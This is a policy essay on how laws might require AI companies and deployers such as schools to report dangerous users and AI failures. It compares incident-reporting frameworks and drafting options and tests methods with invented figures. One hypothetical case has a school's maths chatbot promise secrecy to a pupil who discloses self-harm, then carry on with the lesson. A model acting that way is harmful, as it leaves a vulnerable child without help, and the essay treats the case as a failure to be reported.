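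Geist would require companies to publish their standards for referring users to the police, along with yearly totals. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have done more good than banning her, but thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a proper process and followed it. Diab also prefers voluntary standards, which governments would negotiate with each large provider.

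Publication should come first, because it is easy and would supply numbers that everyone in this debate lacks. But it isn't enough on its own. OpenAI apparently followed its process, and the process was the problem. Under a voluntary system, each company still chooses its own threshold for reporting, and a company that rarely reports may attract users who don't want to be reported. A narrow duty to report would at least give all companies the same minimum.

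### Why a company might stop looking

If a duty begins when a company knows about a threat, the company can avoid the duty by not looking for threats, and the temptation to do so is strong. On the invented platform, careful reviewers dismissed 18 dangerous users by mistake. If one of those users kills somebody, the victim's lawyers will find the flag, the reviewer's name and the decision to do nothing. A rival that never scanned its users' conversations would have no such file. The more careful company would look worse in court, even though it had reported 72 dangerous people to the police and its rival had reported none.

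OpenAI is in a similar position. The families can point to a decision by its staff only because the company monitored the account. It also risks being sued for monitoring users, as the class action over outside reviewers shows. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the safest course is to read fewer conversations.

The wording of *Tarasoff* would help courts act against wilful blindness, because it covers cases where a therapist should have determined that a patient was dangerous as well as cases where she did. But "should have known" is a vague standard for a service with millions of users, and a company worried about breaching it may report everything.

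Lawmakers also cannot simply order platforms to search for dangerous users. The Digital Services Act forbids EU governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor. In the United States, such an order would raise the same Fourth Amendment problem as compulsory scanning for abuse images.

It would be better to reduce the legal risk that platforms take on when they review flagged cases. Child abuse laws give immunity to people who report in good faith, but a platform also needs some protection when it reviews a case properly and decides not to report. The law could protect a company if a trained person read the flag promptly, applied a published standard and recorded the reasons for the decision. This would borrow Geist's idea of judging companies on their process. Victims might lose a claim over a decision that turned out to be disastrous, so the protection shouldn't cover careless reviews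 or a standard that no reasonable company would adopt.

Companies should also have to publish how many conversations their software flags and how many of those a person reads. If a platform's flags fell by 90% in the year after a reporting duty began, a regulator could ask whether its users had become less violent or the company had stopped looking. These figures would not cover models that people run on their own computers, where no company reads the conversations. Some of the most determined users would probably switch to those models.

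## How could a reporting duty for AI deployers be drafted and tested?

A legislature could draft two short duties, one for risk reports and one for failure reports, and introduce them first in randomly chosen places to measure what they add. Researchers have published several designs for AI incident reporting that help with deciding what a failure report should contain, but these offer little guidance on people in danger or on testing whether a duty works.

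### The published designs

Wei and Heim's framework is a list of seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make:

- whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone responsible
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security incidents
- how far a danger must have developed, from a mere hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
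- who may know the reporter's identity
- whether the recipient shares, publishes, audits or punishes afterwards

Wei and Heim used the list to compare nine American industries, but they don't recommend one combination for AI. They also leave open how to define an AI incident and don't weigh the benefits and drawbacks of having a reporting system.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose three reporting channels: compulsory reports from organisations for certain incidents, voluntary reports for others, and a simple form for the public. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. They want all three channels because each one misses incidents. American health care, for example, relied on voluntary reports, and the resulting data had gaps and were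 hard to compare.

*AI Incidents*, a follow-up by Dixon and Frase (2025), says a compulsory report should cover the type and severity of harm, what contributed to it, the circumstances, the people affected and the response. Near misses would also be reportable, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction. Reporting hazards that haven't yet led to any event would stay voluntary.

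Parts of this list suit a developer better than a deployer. It includes an assessment of the incident's ethical impact, as well as a model card and a datasheet, which are technical documents about a model and its training data. A school can't supply most of that, so it should have to report only what it knows. The regulator can get the rest from the provider.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a common format for AI incident reports that anyone can submit. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 items from four existing sources, including an incident database and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29 and made seven compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the sender's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

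The framework makes the date, the name and version of the system, and the organisation behind it optional. That makes sense for a parent who doesn't know which model a chatbot runs on, but without those details a regulator couldn't tell that 200 schools had trouble with the same version of the same product. The framework lets national authorities make more items compulsory, and they should require these from deployers. Each country still has to decide who must report, how quickly, and what happens after a report.

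Both lists of report contents include deliberate misuse as a possible cause of an AI incident. A report in either format could help a regulator count cases of misuse, but police trying to find a dangerous user need a name and an address.

### Critics of compulsory reporting

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for focusing more narrowly on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. He fears that a sweeping duty would burden developers and deployers and produce unnecessary information, and he warns that reports could lead to lawsuits.

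The history of child abuse reporting supports his worry about useless information, but his remedy suits developers of powerful models better than deployers. A tutoring chatbot can give a child terrible advice without having any dangerous capability, so a duty on schools should be limited by the severity of the harm.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, responds to the worry about lawsuits by saying that taking part gives a company evidence that it acted reasonably. This is true if the company fixed the fault it reported, but if it did nothing, the report is evidence that it knew about the fault.

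McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks companies don't share their records of AI harm because they fear liability. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on press reports. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have long experience of collecting reports of these and companies object less. A law limited to security incidents may be the easiest to pass, but it wouldn't cover the tutoring chatbot.

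All reporting could instead be voluntary. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill for a voluntary federal programme and a national database of AI flaws. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar hub in *Message Incoming*. But few companies might join. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part when the American railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system.

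### Drafting a duty to report failures

In the table below, "moderate" means several studies support the same conclusion, though most are from other fields. "Weak" means the support comes from a survey, a single study or common practice. No option has strong evidence because nobody has compared reporting duties for AI deployers.

| Part of the duty | Drafting options | Option the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
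|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Provider, deployer or both; staff and users as well | Both, plus a voluntary channel for staff and users | Moderate: hospitals and employers miss or hide many cases |
| Trigger | Any malfunction; serious harm; near misses | Death, serious injury, discrimination and a short list of near misses | Moderate against a broad trigger; weak for any particular list |
| Threshold | Proof; reasonable belief; a possible link | Information that reasonably suggests the AI system contributed | Weak: hospitals have this threshold and still under-report |
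| Recipient | Provider; existing regulators; a new AI body | One public office that forwards reports to the right regulator, and the provider | Weak: other industries do this, but nobody has compared results |
| Deadline | From 24 hours to 15 days | A short notice within days and details later | Weak: common practice |
| Immunity | None; report kept out of court; full immunity | Report kept out of court | Weak: mostly what professionals say they would do |
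| Sanction | None; fines for silence; fines for empty reports too | Moderate fines that the regulator really imposes, for both | Weak: no study isolates the effect of a penalty |
| Feedback | None; a receipt; the outcome | A case number at once and the outcome later | Very weak: professional opinion |

**The wording of the trigger needs the most care.** Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited a vague duty to hand over documents about safety defects by denying that defects existed or that the problems affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

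Data-breach laws also show how an exemption can leave harmful incidents unreported. A study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 per cent on average when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints are a rough measure of theft, but the study is rare evidence that a duty on companies can reduce harm as well as produce reports. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. An AI law that covered only "malfunctions" would have a similar loophole, since a chatbot that gives harmful advice may be working as designed.

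Near misses are useful for learning, but they are very common. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. A duty to report everything would have produced more than a hundred reports for each one about major harm. The ratio could be far worse for chatbots, because almost any wrong answer about medicine might have hurt somebody. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting with a narrow set of severe events and leaving the rest to voluntary reports. A legislature could still include a few near misses that are easy to recognise and likely to recur.

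The duty should cover deployers because they are often the first to hear of a fault. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a public authority. Similarly, a pupil at a school that uses an AI tool will complain to a teacher before writing to the company that made it.

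If a single office received all reports, the school would not have to work out which regulator is responsible. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes reports of oil spills and railway accidents and forwards each one to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 separate reporting requirements.

Two recent federal bills set different reporting deadlines, though both concern developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report after they know or reasonably believe an incident has happened, and require updates as they learn more. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. No study shows which deadline is better. A first notice that takes ten minutes to write can be due sooner than an explanation of the cause.

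The House bill also grants unusually broad immunity. Courts couldn't admit a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, although claimants could still use facts they found elsewhere. That protection is sensible, and in one survey 72 per cent of doctors said it would make them more likely to report. But the bill would also stop governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except for breaches of the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still respond to a risk to public safety, but a regulator that learned of a recurring fault might have to prove it again before ordering a repair. A law for deployers should copy the protection in court and leave out the limit on regulators.

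A failure duty along these lines could read:

> A deployer must notify the AI incident office within three working days if it has information reasonably suggesting that an AI system's output or action contributed to a person's death or serious injury, to unlawful discrimination, or to a near miss listed in the schedule. The deployer must preserve the relevant records and send further facts as it learns them.

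The law should also say that a deployer "has information" once any employee who supervises the system has it, much as the FDA's rules treat a hospital as having information once its medical staff do.

### Drafting a duty to report people in danger

| Part of the duty | Drafting options | Option the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The person with the suspicion; a named lead; the company | The person, in a school or workplace; the company, on a platform | Moderate that superiors can stop reports; none for platforms |
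| Trigger | Any worrying message; listed dangers | Suspected sexual abuse, including AI images of pupils, and credible threats of serious violence | Moderate for sexual abuse; none for threats |
| Threshold | A software alert; reasonable suspicion; imminent danger | Reasonable suspicion, after a trained person has read any alert | Weak: school records and arithmetic, but no trial |
| Recipient | One hotline; police; child protection; an expert panel | Whoever can deal with that particular danger | Weak: mostly accounts of reports that went to the wrong place |
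| Deadline | Immediately; the same day; several days | Immediately if the danger is imminent, otherwise the same day | None: common sense |
| Immunity | For reports; also for careful decisions not to report | Both, at least for platforms | Weak: every US state protects reporters, so there is nothing to compare |
| Sanction | Prosecution for silence; loss of a job or licence; prosecution for obstruction | Punish deliberate silence and obstruction, and spare honest mistakes | Weak: England's version hasn't started |
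| Feedback | None; the outcome; an explanation | Whether the report met the threshold, and why | Very weak: professional opinion |

A failure report can have a lower threshold than a risk report because a mistaken one does less harm. A school that wrongly blames its chatbot for an injury wastes an hour of the regulator's time, whereas armed officers may come to a pupil's home if the school wrongly tells the police that he is planning an attack.

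Sanctions should differ for the same reason. Heavy fines for missed threats encourage defensive reporting, but fining a company for an empty failure report doesn't, because the company can avoid the fine by adding facts it already has.

Neither duty covers a pupil who is a danger only to herself. The law should instead require the school to offer her help promptly and record what it did. An online decision guide could help staff tell these situations apart.

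### One incident under two drafts

Suppose a 14-year-old, Maya, tells her school's maths chatbot on a Sunday evening that she has been hurting herself. The chatbot replies that many people feel this way, promises to keep her secret and resumes the lesson on fractions. Monitoring software sends the school an alert, which a counsellor reads on Monday morning. Maya has no serious injury, and nothing suggests that anyone is abusing her.

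A broad draft requires everyone who works for a deployer to tell a state hotline within 24 hours if they suspect that an AI system harmed or could have harmed someone, or that a user may be in danger. The narrow draft consists of the two duties above and the duty to offer help.

| | Broad draft | Narrow draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the danger to Maya | The counsellor, her teacher, the head and the IT technician must each report it | The counsellor |
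| Who hears about Maya | The state hotline | Her parents and a doctor or therapist |
| Who reports the chatbot | The same four people, in the same reports | The school's named lead |
| Who hears about the chatbot | The state hotline | The AI incident office and the provider |
| What the report on the chatbot contains | Maya's name and whatever each person remembers | The conversation without her name, the time, and the product and version |
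| Time limit | 24 hours | Help the same day; the failure report within three working days |

Under the broad draft, the hotline receives four reports about Maya, but it probably can't help her and has no way to fix the chatbot. An investigator may visit her parents, and Maya may decide she should have said nothing. The provider may never learn what its chatbot told her.

One advantage of the broad draft is that someone outside the school still hears about Maya if the counsellor misjudges how much danger she is in. The narrow draft needs another safeguard, such as a second staff member who reviews every decision not to call for outside help.

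The narrow draft also works only if its list of near misses includes a chatbot's mishandling of a disclosure of self-harm or abuse. If the duty covered only serious injuries, the school would have nothing to report, because Maya escaped serious injury by luck. The chatbot could then make the same promise to pupils elsewhere until one was badly hurt.

Neither draft would have helped Maya on Sunday night, when nobody was reading the alerts. Helping her then would have required a safer chatbot that referred her to a crisis line and told her plainly that it couldn't keep such a secret.

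### How to tell whether the duty works

The number of reports depends on how much people use AI as well as on how often it fails, so regulators can't judge a duty by that number alone. Gailmard and colleagues point out that reports reveal little about the size of a risk without figures on use. Suppose that deployers file 50 reports about each of two chatbots, one with a million conversations and the other with 100 million. If deployers are equally likely to report a failure of either chatbot, the first fails a hundred times as often per conversation. Deployers should therefore submit yearly figures on use, even if they have no incidents to report.

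**Staggered start dates** would show what the duty adds. A state with 400 school districts could choose 200 by lot to start in the first year and have the rest start a year later. Suppose that in the first year the early districts send 120 failure reports, 45 of which reveal a real fault, while the others voluntarily send 30, 20 of which do. The duty has then added 90 reports and 25 real faults, or about 28 real faults per 100 extra reports. Because the state chose the early districts by lot, differences in wealth or care between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result.

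The comparison may understate the duty's effect, because news of the law could encourage districts where it starts later to report as well. Deaths and serious injuries may be too rare for one year's figures to show an effect. The method also suits schools and employers better than platforms, because a country has only a few large chatbot companies and each serves every district.

The regulator could test whether deployers report the right things by sending each one 40 invented cases, 20 of which meet the reporting threshold. If one company reports 18 of those 20 and 15 of the others, while a second reports 14 of the 20 and 2 of the others, the first misses fewer reportable cases, but the second is better at telling which cases meet the threshold.

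People who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, so some test cases should be unannounced. To test failure reporting, an inspector could pose as a customer and complain about harmful advice. Unannounced tests of risk reporting are more dangerous because a platform that believes an invented threat may call the police. The regulator would have to warn the police in advance and intercept the report.

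Auditors look for incidents that deployers did not report. Suppose a company closed 2,000 chatbot complaints last year without reporting any. An auditor reads a random 200 and finds six that met the reporting threshold, or 3 per cent, which suggests about 60 in all. Because the sample is small, the true figure could easily be between about 30 and 130. Reviews of hospital records have used the same idea to find harm that internal reporting systems missed.

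Auditors can find only what somebody wrote down or the software saved. For risk reports, they would have to read private conversations, so they should work from small samples with the names removed.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Researchers have used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many workplace injuries went unrecorded.

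Suppose that deployers report 60 incidents in a year, and that the regulator finds 50 through users' complaints. Fifteen incidents are on both lists. Of the 50 incidents that users complained about, deployers had therefore reported 15, or 30 per cent. If deployers also reported 30 per cent of all incidents, their 60 reports imply a total of 200:

total = (60 × 50) ÷ 15 = 200

The two lists together contain 95 different incidents, so if the total is about 200, about 105 never came to light. Because only 15 incidents appear on both lists, the true total could be roughly 130 to 260 from chance alone.

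The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that deployers are just as likely to report an incident whether or not a user complains about it. That will often be false, because a serious injury is more likely to lead to both a complaint and a report, and a complaint may itself prompt the deployer to report. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

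The figures below add up to the same 60, 50 and 15, but the true total is 280.

| | Reported by deployers | Found through complaints | On both lists | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Less serious incidents | 40 | 30 | 5 | 240 |
| All incidents | 60 | 50 | 15 | 280 |

Within each group the lists are independent, and the formula gives the right answer. If the regulator applies the formula to all the incidents at once, it gives a total of 200, which is 80 too low. Deployers then appear to have reported 30 per cent of incidents, but they actually reported 21 per cent. The regulator should therefore make a separate estimate for each level of severity and, if it has enough cases, for each type of deployer.

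The estimate can also be too high. If deployers settle with users who might otherwise complain, and then report those incidents themselves, the overlap will be too small. Poor matching has the same effect. If the regulator fails to match five complaints to reports it already has, the overlap falls from 15 to 10 and the estimate rises from 200 to 300. A shared case number would prevent many matching errors.

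No version of the method can count harm that neither deployers nor users could notice, such as hiring software rejecting older applicants. Finding those cases takes an audit of the software's decisions.

The legislature should fund these tests in the law that creates the duty, and start collecting complaints and usage figures before the duty begins. Gailmard and colleagues suggest regular reviews and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. A duty that expires after five years would give the regulator and the companies a reason to have the results ready by then.
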